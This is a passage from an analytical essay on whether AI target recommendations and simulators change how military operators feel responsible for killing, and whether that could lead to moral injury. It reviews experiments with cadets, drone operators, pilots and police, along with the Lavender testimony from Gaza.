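In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with members of the Belgian armed forces. Two participants sat facing each other, and one pressed a key marked "SHOCK" or "NO SHOCK". They swapped roles halfway through, so both knew that the shocks were real and painful. The 39 civilian students had a weaker sense of agency under orders, as in the earlier experiment. Orders made no clear difference for the 38 first-year officer cadets.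 A second study tested 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets had a clearly weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely.

The researchers conclude that regularly following orders weakens the sense of agency even when a person is free to choose, and that officer training may restore it by stressing accountability. The first conclusion is less certain than it sounds because they subtracted each participant's own average from that person's estimates, which removes most of any overall difference between groups. If orders don't affect a group's sense of agency, the group will therefore score close to zero in both conditions, whether that sense is strong or absent.

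Brain recordings, which the researchers did not adjust in this way, support the conclusion better. Privates had a weaker early response to the tone than senior cadets, both when following orders and when choosing freely. But senior cadets also had much more education, and nobody measured the same people before and after training, so the training may not have caused the difference.

People who obey an order lose some of their sense of agency, and it doesn't seem to pass to whoever gave the order. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who pressed a key, and a victim. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed, and so did commanders when they made someone else act. If this applies to autonomous weapons, the operator and the officer who authorised the system could each feel that the killing was mostly not their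 doing.

Refusing an order may not restore the sense of agency either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone else. An operator who rejects a target might likewise not feel fully responsible for sparing someone.

An operator can usually reject a software recommendation without disobeying anyone, which is an important difference from an order. That difference may become small if a commander expects dozens of approvals a day.

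### Advice from a machine

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 Belgian military cadets act as drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. In the hard cases, an attack would kill the enemy but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability between 10% and 50% depending on how close they were. The cadets worked with a basic display, then with an added scale showing the risk to allies, or with a system that recommended whether to attack. They rated their responsibility for their decisions once for each type of support.

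*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, with 36 cadets and officers, which added civilians and buildings to the risks. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and rated their responsibility after each decision. Both experiments used a scale from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

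| Experiment | Condition | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Salatino and colleagues, 2023 | Basic display | 84 |
| | Display of the risk to allies | 72 |
| | Recommendation to attack or not | 59 |
| Salatino and colleagues, 2025 | No AI advice | 75 |
| | AI advice | 69 |
| | 15 seconds to decide | 73 |
| | 4 seconds to decide | 71 |

People felt less responsible with AI support in both experiments, as the moral buffer predicts. The size of the effect is much less certain, since it was 25 points on a 200-point scale in the first experiment but only 6 in the second. The first experiment may have exaggerated the difference, because cadets gave one rating for each type of support and could easily see what the researchers were comparing. Even with a recommendation on the screen, participants on average placed themselves well towards the responsible end of the scale.

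The 2023 recommendations had no clear effect on how often the cadets attacked. With the recommendations, cadets picked the option with the lowest expected allied losses in 96% of cases, compared with 93% when they saw only the risk scale. The system calculated expected losses correctly, so following it was reasonable. Salatino's team published a related experiment in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, in which cadets received advice from either an aggressive or a conservative AI. Their decisions in the hard cases shifted with the advice, and they felt less responsible with both systems.

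Software's advice may matter less when operators can see the situation for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulated battlefield experiments from 2024 in which an AI that helped people interpret what they saw had no significant influence on their decisions to shoot. The situations were fairly simple, and participants trusted what they saw. A person reading a name on a list has much less information against which to check the software's selection.

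In the 2023 experiment, the cadets' ratings of their own responsibility fell steeply, but their estimates of the delay between action and tone did not change with the level of support. An earlier study in a flight simulator had found a weaker sense of agency with more automation. By contrast, PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which participants felt less in control when they worked with a virtual partner, but their time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency. A change in this timing measure, known as intentional binding, is therefore poor evidence of how guilty or responsible an operator will feel, and the same caution applies to the results on obeying orders.

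A larger experiment suggests that having a real alternative is important. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 online volunteers to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The software showed six possible actions, but some participants could choose from only four, two or one. In the final emergency every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating their moral responsibility.

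Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Those with two, four or six actions didn't differ reliably in how responsible they felt. The paper's abstract says that views of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six.

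An operator who rejects a proposed target may save the person on the screen. Participants in the group with one action could also reject the action they were offered, but this couldn't save the drone, and across all the groups people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Because rejecting a strike may change the outcome, the operator's choice should stay meaningful as long as she knows enough to judge the target. If she knows only a name and a score, she has little basis for rejecting the target.

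### Calculating the operator's causal share

An operator who feels less responsible when software recommends a target may be judging her influence correctly. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring that influence with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and one with two equally likely possibilities has an entropy of one bit.

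For a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the final decision to a person, the formula is:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome (attack or no attack), and Y is the machine's classification (target or not). H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the classification is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The model attributes all of the remaining uncertainty to the person.

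Suppose the machine classifies half of all cases as targets, and the operator follows it 95% of the time for both classifications. Half of the cases then end in an attack, so H(Z) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286

The operator's share is therefore about 0.29, even though she makes the final decision every time. If she followed the machine in 99% of cases, her share would be only 0.08. If her decisions were unrelated to the machine's classifications, her share would be 1.

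Douer and Meyer also calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do. In their main example, the operator's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects. It rises if she and the machine's designers disagree strongly about how serious different mistakes are, because she then has reason to ignore even a very accurate machine. Her share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or attacks unless she stops it, but this result ignores time. In a real attack, an operator who hesitates would stop a weapon that needs approval but let one that doesn't fire.

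The formula measures how well the machine's output predicts the result, not how much thought the operator contributed. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. Someone who studied every target and rejected 5% for good reasons would have the same share as someone who rejected 5% by pressing the wrong key. The share can be low even when the machine is inaccurate. In the simulated drone strikes of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, the AI's feedback was random, but a participant who nearly always followed it would have a low share.

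The result also depends heavily on which cases a researcher counts. In a hypothetical case, software screens 10,000 people, flags 100 and shows only those to an operator, who approves 95 for attack. Across all 10,000 people, the operator's share is about 0.04, because the software had already ruled out almost everyone. Among the 100 flagged people, the software classified everyone as a target, so only the operator's decisions explain why some were attacked and others weren't, and the operator's share is 1. An army could quote the second figure as proof of human control, but the first is more relevant to how much the operator influenced who would die.

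Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. A causal share of 0.29 does not make an operator 29% to blame. If she could see children in a house and approved the strike anyway, her low share would not excuse her, because it measures her average influence across many cases, not what she knew in that one. An operator who had no way to detect a mistake may have done nothing wrong, even if the rules made her formally responsible. Douer and Meyer warn that treating that operator as responsible could expose her to unjustified legal liability and self-blame, which is close to what Elish describes.

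How responsible people feel can also differ from their causal share. In two laboratory experiments published in 2021, the same researchers found that how responsible people rated themselves generally rose and fell with the share the model predicted. But participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better machine, and so took on a larger share than if they had used it well. Nobody was harmed in those experiments, so they don't show how guilty people would feel after a death.

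### What targeting officers in Gaza said

The best-known testimony from people who approved targets suggested by software comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call, and The Guardian published parts of their testimony. The officers described Lavender as a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it listed as many as 37,000 people at one stage, and that the army used its output widely after a sample check found it was right about 90% of the time.

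One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and feeling that they had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the testimony, the check was often little more than confirming that the target was a man. Other officers said their superiors constantly pressed them to produce more targets.

Another officer described what sounds very much like a moral buffer. Everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the officer said, and "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The same officer trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In this account, the software made the work easier to bear and also took over a judgement that grief and anger might have distorted.

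The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts had to check independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Later reporting has made parts of this denial hard to accept. A week after the interviews appeared, The Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. He also said that people made the final decisions. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that senior Israeli officers had disagreed about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. The same month, a New York Times investigation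 found that the military had loosened its rules after October 7 and let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in many strikes. The military acknowledged the change but said it followed the law.

These reports support the claims that software helped to identify suspected militants and that the military accepted greater risks to civilians. They don't establish how long a typical officer spent on each target. The testimony is also weak evidence about the officers' mental health, because six people who chose to speak to a critical publication are unlikely to be typical, and the published interviews don't include any measure of guilt, shame or symptoms. Officers might also have reacted differently to feeling like a stamp of approval, with some protected by it and others humiliated.

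### Which prediction fits better

The evidence so far favours a weak form of the moral buffer. Cadets in three experiments felt less responsible with AI support, civilian volunteers felt less responsible when software left them one option, and one officer in Gaza said that a machine had made the work easier. But the cadets still felt largely responsible, so software seems to reduce the feeling without removing it. None of the experiments tested whether feeling less responsible prevents guilt or shame after a real death.

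There is less evidence for the crumple zone in military operators. The Uber case shows that legal blame can fall on the person closest to a machine, but not that it usually does, or how the blame would affect an operator. The feelings of betrayal and helplessness that the theory predicts are plausible, especially after a known mistake, but researchers have not compared people given targets by software with people given targets by human commanders.

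Both predictions could come true for the same person. An officer might approve targets with little distress because the software seems reliable, then learn a year later that some of the people had no connection with any armed group. Knowing that the software chose them may be less comforting once the officer wonders why nobody allowed more than 20 seconds to check. The experiments couldn't detect such a change because they measured responsibility only during the session, with no follow-up months or years later.

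The cadets had to decide whether to start an attack, and the volunteers had to choose how to save a delivery drone. No participant watched a weapon begin an attack that would go ahead unless they stopped it, which is the task closest to supervising an autonomous weapon. We don't know whether people who let such an attack continue feel that they killed someone, failed to save someone, or only watched.

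## How much of the bodily response a simulator reproduces

Salatino's cadets knew that nobody would die, so their bodies may have reacted less than they would in a real attack. The drone operator told Campo that his first real strike surprised him, even after so many practice shots, but he was comparing the two from memory, without measurements. The best measurements come from pilots of crewed aircraft, who can fly the same mission in a simulator and in the air while wearing the same heart monitor.

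### The same flight in a simulator and in the air

*Impact of Real and Simulated Flights on Psychophysiological Response of Military Pilots* (Fuentes-García, Clemente-Suárez and colleagues, 2021) recorded the heart rates of 12 experienced Spanish fighter pilots during two 45-minute missions in the F-5 jet, one real and one simulated. The pilots flew the missions on consecutive days in random order, and each included air-to-air manoeuvres, an attack on a ground target and a landing. Their heart rates averaged 70 beats a minute at rest beforehand, 71 in the simulator and 94 in the air, so the simulated mission barely raised them.

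Other comparisons differ on the size of the gap. In *Heart-Rate Responses to Real and Simulated BA Hawk MK 51 Flight*, Ylönen and colleagues (1997) had five flight instructors and five cadets of the Finnish Air Force fly a mission in a simulator and then in a Hawk jet trainer. The jet stayed below 2 G, or twice the normal force of gravity, and mean heart rates did not differ significantly between the two flights. In *Comparison of Cardiac Activity and Subjective Measures During Virtual Reality*, ten pilots flew circuits of an airfield in a DR400, a light propeller aircraft, and in a simulator where they wore a virtual-reality headset and sat on a moving platform. Their heart rates were about 20 beats per minute higher in the real aircraft.

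Three other studies measured more than heart rate. Dahlström and Nählinder's *Mental Workload in Aircraft and Simulator During Basic Civil Aviation Training* (2009) also tracked eye movements. Johannes, Rothe and colleagues' *Psychophysiological Assessment in Pilots Performing Challenging Simulated and Real Flight Maneuvers* (2017) combined heart, skin and pulse signals into one arousal score for pilots of AWACS radar aircraft practising aerial refuelling. Veltman's *A comparative study of psychophysiological reactions during simulator and real flight* (2002) also measured breathing, blinking and cortisol. His participants were taking selection tests, so they had good reason to try hard in both the simulator and the aircraft.

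| Study | People and task | Measure | Real flight compared with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuentes-García and colleagues | 12 Spanish fighter pilots, attack mission | Mean heart rate | 94 against 71 beats a minute |
| | | RMSSD | 33 against 39 ms, not a significant difference |
| Ylönen and colleagues | 10 Finnish military pilots, low-G flight | Mean heart rate | No significant difference |
| *Comparison of Cardiac Activity and Subjective Measures During Virtual Reality* | 10 pilots, airfield circuits | Heart rate and its variability | About 20 beats a minute higher; variability lower |
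| *Mental Workload in Aircraft and Simulator During Basic Civil Aviation Training* | 11 student pilots, training flights | Heart rate | Similar overall, but higher in some parts of the flight |
| Johannes and colleagues | 5 novices at refuelling an AWACS | Arousal score during contact | 8.4 against 7.1 |
| | 10 pilots proficient at it | Arousal score during contact | 8.5 against 8.8, not a significant difference |
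| Veltman | People taking pilot selection tests | Heart rate, its variability, breathing rate | Similar |
| | | Cortisol | Large rise after the flight, none after the simulator |

### What causes the gap

Acceleration could explain the Spanish result, but it does not seem to explain every gap between real and simulated flight. In a tight turn, blood drains towards a fighter pilot's legs, and the heart speeds up to keep the brain supplied. The Finnish jets turned more gently, and their pilots showed no clear gap. But a DR400 flying circuits also puts very little strain on the body, and its pilots' heart rates were still much higher than in virtual reality. The Finnish study may also have missed a real gap. All ten pilots flew the simulator first, so practice may have calmed them before they reached the jet, and a study of ten people can easily miss a difference of several beats a minute.

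A real aircraft can also crash, and Fuentes-García and colleagues suggest that risk and responsibility made their pilots more anxious before the real flight. But the average score for anxious thoughts was slightly lower before the real flight (6.92) than before the simulated one (7.00). These experienced pilots may not have been worried, or the questionnaire, which was designed for people about to compete in sport, may not have measured their worry well.

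Air refuelling is a better test of danger, because the AWACS is a heavy aircraft that can't turn as sharply as a fighter. During contact it flies about 15 feet from the tanker, and the fuel boom passes very close to the cockpit windows. The simulator reproduced the motion and the view. For the five novices, who had over 2,000 flying hours but little practice at refuelling this aircraft, arousal was significantly higher in the air than in the simulator. The ten proficient pilots showed no such difference.

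Both groups reacted about equally in the air, and the novices differed mainly by reacting less in the simulator. This doesn't fit very well with the explanation that novices fear the real task and lose that fear with experience. Someone who has refuelled a real AWACS may remember what it is like to have another aircraft so close, and a simulator may bring some of that back. If so, the response to a simulator depends partly on experience of the real task, which is a problem for testing people on a weapon that none of them has used. This is only a possibility, since there were five novices and the direct test of whether the groups differed in the gap between simulator and air was not significant (p = 0.095).

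Simulators seem to do better at reproducing mental effort. In the virtual-reality study, take-off and landing were more demanding than the quiet leg between them, as in the real aircraft, though overall heart rate was lower. *Models of Pilot Performance for Systems and Mission Evaluation* (Svensson, Angelborg-Thanderz and Wilson, 1999) cites earlier Swedish research that similarly found heart rate changed less in the simulator but tended to rise and fall with the same parts of the mission.

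In their own study, Swedish fighter pilots answered the same questionnaires after real and simulated missions, and the links between difficulty, workload and performance were broadly alike in both. The important exception was motivation, which was higher on harder missions in the air but lower on harder missions in the simulator. Losing a simulated fight has few consequences, so some pilots may have stopped trying as hard, which would lower their heart rates for reasons unrelated to fear.

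Anticipation can strengthen the bodily response in a simulator. When Dahlström and Nählinder's students faced a rejected take-off or an engine failure in the simulator, their heart rates began to rise before the supposedly unexpected event. In the aircraft, the rise had more to do with handling the problem. Students know that instructors like to stage emergencies, so they prepare for one. An operator in a two-hour test might likewise be waiting for a wrongful target, and so be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

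Cortisol shows most clearly how the choice of measure can change the answer. If Veltman had recorded only heart rate and breathing, he could have concluded that the simulator reproduced the flight, but the saliva samples showed a large difference in cortisol. He thinks G-forces were the most likely cause, but the real flight also added danger, and his comparison couldn't separate the two. The simulator's lack of effect on cortisol is surprising because someone was judging the participants there too, and Dickerson and Kemeny found that being judged usually raises cortisol.

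### What a drone station could show

Reaper crews in Nevada would allow a much cleaner comparison of simulated and real missions than jet pilots do, because neither their simulator nor their real station exposes them to acceleration or danger. If the video, radio traffic and workload also matched, most of the remaining difference in bodily response would come from knowing that a real person might die. None of the flight studies could isolate the effect of that knowledge.

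Researchers could build a simulated mission from the recording of a real strike by another crew, then compare crews' bodily responses to it with their responses to a real mission of the same length and type. But they couldn't randomly assign crews to carry out strikes. Crews would also know before each mission whether it was real, so the comparison would measure the whole effect of that knowledge, including any dread beforehand, not just the reaction to the explosion.

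Police command exercises give some idea of how the body responds to a simulator. In *Physiological Responses to Organizational Stressors Among Police Managers*, Di Nota, Scott and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced Finnish officers to direct the response to a mass shooting from a computer. The officers heard sirens and dispatch reports, and at seven points they had 20 seconds to type a decision. Their heart rates peaked at only 85 beats a minute on average, compared with 77 at rest.

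Three days later, the officers had to tell an actor that he wouldn't be promoted. He slammed his hands on the table and shouted, and their heart rates peaked at an average of 119 beats per minute, about 33 above that day's resting rate. The confrontation had a much larger effect than the fictional massacre on a screen, even though the officers had attended lectures on managing stress in between. Putting a hostile instructor behind the operators in a drone simulator could probably raise their heart rates too, but it wouldn't make the person on the screen seem more real.

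### Mock captivity

The strongest evidence that training can cause severe stress comes from American survival schools, which prepare troops for capture through courses in survival, evasion, resistance and escape (SERE). After some teaching, instructors hold the trainees in a mock prison camp and interrogate them. The trainees know they are on a course and that the interrogators work for their own side.

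In *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, a study of SERE trainees, heart rate during the second mock interrogation peaked at an average of 173.5 beats a minute, a rate most people reach only through hard exercise. Cortisol was five times its level on an evening during the classroom week, whereas a standard laboratory stress test with a speech and arithmetic raises it two- or threefold. The researchers write that these changes exceeded those typical of skydivers or of surgeons performing difficult operations.

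The result holds in more than one group of trainees. Morgan, Wang and colleagues, in *Hormone profiles in humans experiencing military survival training*, took saliva from 109 people at several points in the Army course. Cortisol was highest after interrogation and still raised at recovery, and testosterone dropped within 12 hours of capture. A simulation can therefore produce a severe bodily response.

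How the schools produce the bodily response matters as much as its size. The captivity is simulated, but the soldiers really do go hungry and lose sleep. *Plasma neuropeptide-Y concentrations in humans exposed to military survival training* describes the stress as physical and environmental as well as psychological, and calls it a reasonable analogue to the stress of war. In a similar course, described in *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* (Wisén, Larsson and colleagues, 2022), one group of 20 soldiers spent 48 hours on intense tasks before their capture. During an interrogation, the prisoner also can't control what happens and is judged throughout, and these are the two features that raised cortisol most in the laboratory.

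All of this happens to the trainee himself. A drone operator in a safe control station faces a different kind of stress, which comes from what he may do to someone else. Keeping him awake and hungry before a simulated strike might raise his cortisol as much as a real strike would, but without reproducing that source of stress.

High cortisol doesn't necessarily mean poor coping. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a study of 44 soldiers on a survival course, where those with a larger cortisol response to interrogation tended to perform better (r = 0.45). Another survival-school study, *Relationships Among Plasma Dehydroepiandrosterone Sulfate and Cortisol Levels*, measured both cortisol and DHEA-S, a hormone that may protect the brain under stress. Among its 25 participants, those with more DHEA-S relative to cortisol felt less detached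 from reality and performed better. Checking only whether a simulator produces enough cortisol would miss the balance between the two hormones.

### When the opponent shoots back

Police training comes closer to an operator's job because the officer has to decide whether to use lethal force. In *A Reasonable Officer*, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022) sent 122 Canadian officers, one at a time, to a mock apartment where a man had been drinking. He held a knife to his own throat, then threw it down. Later he pulled out a gun and started shooting at the officer. The guns fired laser pulses, but a hit gave the officer an electric shock in the abdomen. The officers had felt the mildest shock beforehand and knew that a hit would bring the strongest.

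Heart rate during the confrontation peaked at an average of 150 beats a minute, about 75 above rest. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that this response was close to that in real encounters, which they give as 146. Among the officers, 88% reported at least a little tunnel vision, and 91% reported at least a little sense of acting on automatic pilot.

That figure comes from *Stress-Activity Mapping* (2019), an earlier study in which 64 officers wore heart monitors during ordinary shifts and answered 754 calls. It isn't an average of measured heart rates. The researchers used a statistical model to predict the rate for a very urgent call in which an officer, walking with a gun drawn, clears a home and arrests someone:

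63.1 (rest) + 28.7 (model's starting value) + 5.6 (very urgent call) + 4.1 (weapon reported) + 12.7 (walking) + 7.6 (gun drawn) + 18.2 (encounter) + 6.5 (arrest) ≈ 146

In the calls where officers drew a gun, heart rate peaked at an average of 67.5 beats a minute above rest, or about 131 if those officers had the group's average resting rate. The scenario's 75-beat rise was at least as large as in these real calls.

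But the two situations weren't equally dangerous, because a man shot at every officer in the scenario, while the real calls with a drawn gun included searches of empty buildings. The results suggest that a simulated gunfight affects the heart about as much as a real call in which an officer draws a gun. A real gunfight might have a much larger effect, but researchers would find it hard to stage one and measure it.

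The officers in the scenario also started out more tense. Their heart rate peaked about 41 beats per minute above rest while they were still receiving the radio call, compared with 26 at the same stage of an average real call. They knew that the researchers had planned something and that it might hurt, whereas most real calls end without violence.

Research on tactical officers supports the claim that realistic training can match the stress response of police work. Andersen, Pitel and colleagues (2016), in *Highly realistic scenario based training simulates the psychophysiology*, found that stress responses in realistic scenarios correlated with responses on active duty. Responses to classroom scenarios were minimal and unrelated to either. A correlation shows only that people who react most in one setting tend to react most in the other, but the levels look similar too. For 24 tactical officers,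 Di Nota and colleagues list average peak heart rates of 149 beats a minute in scenarios and 146 in the field. Part of that similarity may come from physical effort, since tactical officers move about in both.

A simulator that fails to engage operators could plausibly also make them perform worse than they would in a real attack. Judith Andersen, the psychologist who led the research on tactical officers, told the police magazine Blue Line that officers made fewer lethal-force errors in live scenarios than in video ones, and that their heart rates rose more in the live scenarios. She thinks they were more engaged when facing a real person. The live and video scenarios also had different content, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

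### Stress exposure training

Some trainers use simulated stress to prepare people for real stress. In stress exposure training, instructors usually explain how stress affects the body and mind, then teach the skill and ways to control the stress reaction, such as slow breathing. Trainees then practise while the instructors gradually add pressure. The order matters because someone who hasn't yet learned to work the controls may learn little from practising under stress.

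Baldwin and colleagues cite meta-analyses and reviews from sport, medicine, policing and the military which found that practice under pressure improves performance, particularly when the pressure resembles that of the job. They also cite evidence that the benefit can extend to new tasks and new sources of stress. Some police training uses biofeedback, in which officers watch their own heart signals while learning to calm themselves. In earlier studies by Andersen's group, this lowered officers' peak heart rates in training scenarios and helped them recover faster.

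However, people can perform better without being physically calmer. In Baldwin's shooting scenario, average performance scores rose from about 50% among officers with basic training to 74% among elite tactical officers, but heart rate was similar at every level of training. Tactical teams choose people who are already good, so the comparison doesn't prove that the courses caused the difference in scores.

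Officers with more training were also more likely to make one serious mistake, which was to shoot the man while he was threatening only himself with the knife. Fourteen officers did this, and the odds were 37% higher with each step up the eight levels of training. With so few cases, the true effect could be close to zero. But repeatedly rehearsing shooting might make people quicker to shoot as well as better at it. An operator who may need to stop an attack should practise holding fire under pressure at least as often as firing.

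How far any of this carries over to real events is much less certain. In *Using Biofeedback while Immersed in a Stressful Videogame*, soldiers learned to control their stress while playing a frightening game. The researchers then tested them on battlefield first aid, measured their cortisol and heart rates, and had instructors rate them without knowing who had done the training. According to the paper's title, the biofeedback worked, but the battlefield test was also a simulation. *Testing the Efficacy of a 1-Day Police Decision-Making and Autonomic Modulation Intervention* (Di Nota, Arpaia and colleagues, 2021) lists how much training is needed for skills to transfer to the field as one of the urgent open questions in police education.

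*Stress-Activity Mapping* covered 754 real police calls and found that officers with more kinds of training had about the same heart rates as their colleagues, after allowing for the type of call and how fast the officer was moving. This is a weak test of the method, because the officers' courses, which included martial arts and active-shooter training, may have involved little deliberate practice at managing stress. But it does suggest that ordinary police training doesn't make real calls much less stressful for the body.

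### Why the same heart rate can mean different things

Flight simulators reproduce the rise and fall of heart rate during a task better than they reproduce its level. A simulation can match or exceed the heart rates of real work when it adds movement, pain or a hostile person. Severe mock captivity can also raise cortisol far above normal, which Veltman's flight simulator did not do. The results for heart rate variability are mixed and come from small samples. Heart rate barely changed in the Finnish command exercise, which is the closest example to the situation of someone who sits at a screen and knows that nothing will happen to anyone.

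Even a perfect match in heart rate would be weak evidence that a simulator had reproduced an operator's state of mind. In the model of police calls, walking at a normal pace raises heart rate by about 13 beats a minute, and drawing a gun raises it by fewer than eight. *Monitoring the impact of scenario-based use-of-force simulations*, a study of a Canadian police refresher course, found that heart rate rose during verbal and physical contact in every scenario, including the control. The study describes this pattern as consistent with real police work, but heart rate could not be used to tell the scenarios apart.

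Heart rate is also a poor guide to perception and performance. In Baldwin's shooting scenario, officers with higher heart rates were no more likely to report tunnel vision or other distortions, and heart rate was unrelated to their performance. Higher scores on an index of sympathetic activity, calculated from the timing of heartbeats, did predict somewhat worse performance (r = −0.29), which is a reason to record more than heart rate.

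A person's body can also change without the person reporting more stress. *Stress level and heart rate variability in police post-occurrence of bank robbery* describes elite officers who wore heart monitors and filled in stress questionnaires at the start and end of a shift in which they responded to a real robbery. By evening, one measure of their heart rate variability had fallen by 40%, but their answers about stress had hardly changed. Twelve hours of work could explain some of the fall. Their answers may have stayed similar because they were used to such calls, or reluctant to admit that this one had bothered them.

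Two operators can have the same heart rate for different reasons, so a matching heart rate doesn't show that a simulator has reproduced the distress of a real attack. Suppose two operators each have a heart rate of 95 beats per minute while deciding whether to stop an attack. One is in a simulator and worried about failing in front of an instructor, while the other is watching a real street and has just seen a child walk into it.

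## Why the moral response differs when no one can be harmed

An operator who sees a real child walk into the street may be about to let that child die, which gives him a reason for distress that nobody in a simulator has. The usual argument for why simulators fail to reproduce the moral response starts from this difference. On Litz and colleagues' account, moral injury begins when people believe they have done, or failed to prevent, something seriously wrong. Someone in a low-stakes simulator knows the figures on the screen aren't real people, so he can't believe he has killed one. The simulator therefore lacks the cause of moral injury, and more realistic images wouldn't change that.

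This argument depends on what a person believes happened, not on what really happened. Someone who wrongly thinks he has killed a family could suffer for years. An operator who does kill one by mistake, but never finds out, has nothing to feel guilty about as far as he knows. The argument therefore supports the claim that present simulators don't reproduce the moral response, since their users know that no one can be harmed. It may also support the stronger claim that no ethical simulator could reproduce it. But it doesn't support the claim that no simulator of any kind could, because a simulator might fool its users. Psychologists working for the US Army tried this in the 1950s.

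### A staged accident

Psychologists studying how soldiers perform under the stress of combat began by making their exercises as realistic as they could. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes one in which soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet above the ground while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead. Observers found it convincing, but most of the soldiers said they felt excitement and enjoyment. Their blood and urine changed, though fatigue could explain that. In another exercise, soldiers were harassed for three days, with little sleep and small, cold rations, yet they tended to be less upset than a comparison group who spent the time playing cards, reading and relaxing. The psychologists concluded that soldiers generally didn't believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat.

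They then staged accidents instead of simulating combat. In one experiment, a researcher took a trainee to an isolated bunker, asked him to connect some coloured wires and throw a switch, and left him alone. When the trainee threw the switch, five pounds of TNT exploded in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom said that someone might be hurt and asked, "are you sure you did that wiring right?" A few minutes later the voice reported that a man was in a bad way and told the trainee to phone for help, but the phone didn't work. He had to try to repair it while further messages described the struggle to keep the man alive. The voice was a recording, and the explosion had injured nobody.

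The 28 trainees who went through this described feeling scared, shaky and somehow responsible for the man's injuries. Some mentally rechecked the wiring. One convinced himself that the messages weren't meant for him, and sat doing nothing. The trainees also chose more negative words for their feelings than 43 others who repaired the same phone either to order rations or as a test. Eosinophils, white blood cells that usually become scarcer during stress, had fallen in 15 of the 16 men for whom the researchers report a comparison with a later day. Neither comparison group showed a clear change.

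This is strong evidence that a staged event can make people feel that they have hurt someone. It is much weaker evidence about moral injury, because a psychologist told each man the truth within about an hour. Most were then obviously relieved and in high spirits, though a few seemed angry but wouldn't say so. The researchers found no ill effects when they interviewed the men again a week or two later, although recruits may have been reluctant to complain to people working for the Army. The guilt apparently faded once the men learned the truth, which fits the idea that the false belief was causing it. Nobody knows what would have happened to a trainee who held that belief for a year.

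### Why researchers can't repeat it

None of the trainees had agreed to take part, because Berkun and colleagues thought that asking for volunteers would spoil the surprise. The psychologist Stanley Milgram did use volunteers at Yale University in the early 1960s, but he misled them about what they were volunteering for. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) summarises his method. Participants thought they were helping with a study of punishment and learning, and an experimenter told them to give another person a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The other person was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the actor's screams. Almost all the participants showed signs of distress, and the ethical controversy that followed ended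 this line of research.

Modern rules would prohibit both experiments in their original form. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. US federal rules, which also cover Pentagon-funded research, let a review board waive informed consent only if a study involves no more than minimal risk and meets other conditions. A study that made volunteers believe they had killed someone would fail both tests because it would be trying to cause severe distress.

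Telling participants the truth afterwards might not repair all the damage, because participants who learn that nobody died still know what they were willing to do. If an armed force deceived its own serving operators to study moral injury, the study could also cause it, because betrayal by those in charge is a potentially morally injurious event.

Such tricks could also make real attacks more dangerous. Some trainees in the bunker reassured themselves that those in charge would never let them set off an explosion that might hurt somebody. An operator who has learned that some attacks that seem real are tests might find the same reassurance during a real attack and be slower to stop it.

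Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, partly got round these restrictions by restaging Milgram's procedure with 14 professional actors. The actors developed characters with a director and entered the laboratory without knowing everything about the situation. Actors can agree to this kind of immersion in advance, but their distress may belong partly to the role, and it is hard to see how an armed force could use the method to test ordinary operators.

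The claim that ethical simulators can't reproduce the full moral response is therefore well supported, at least if that response depends on believing that one has killed. The obstacle is moral and applies mainly to serious harm. Researchers may still let people believe they are causing minor pain.

### Choosing to hurt someone a little

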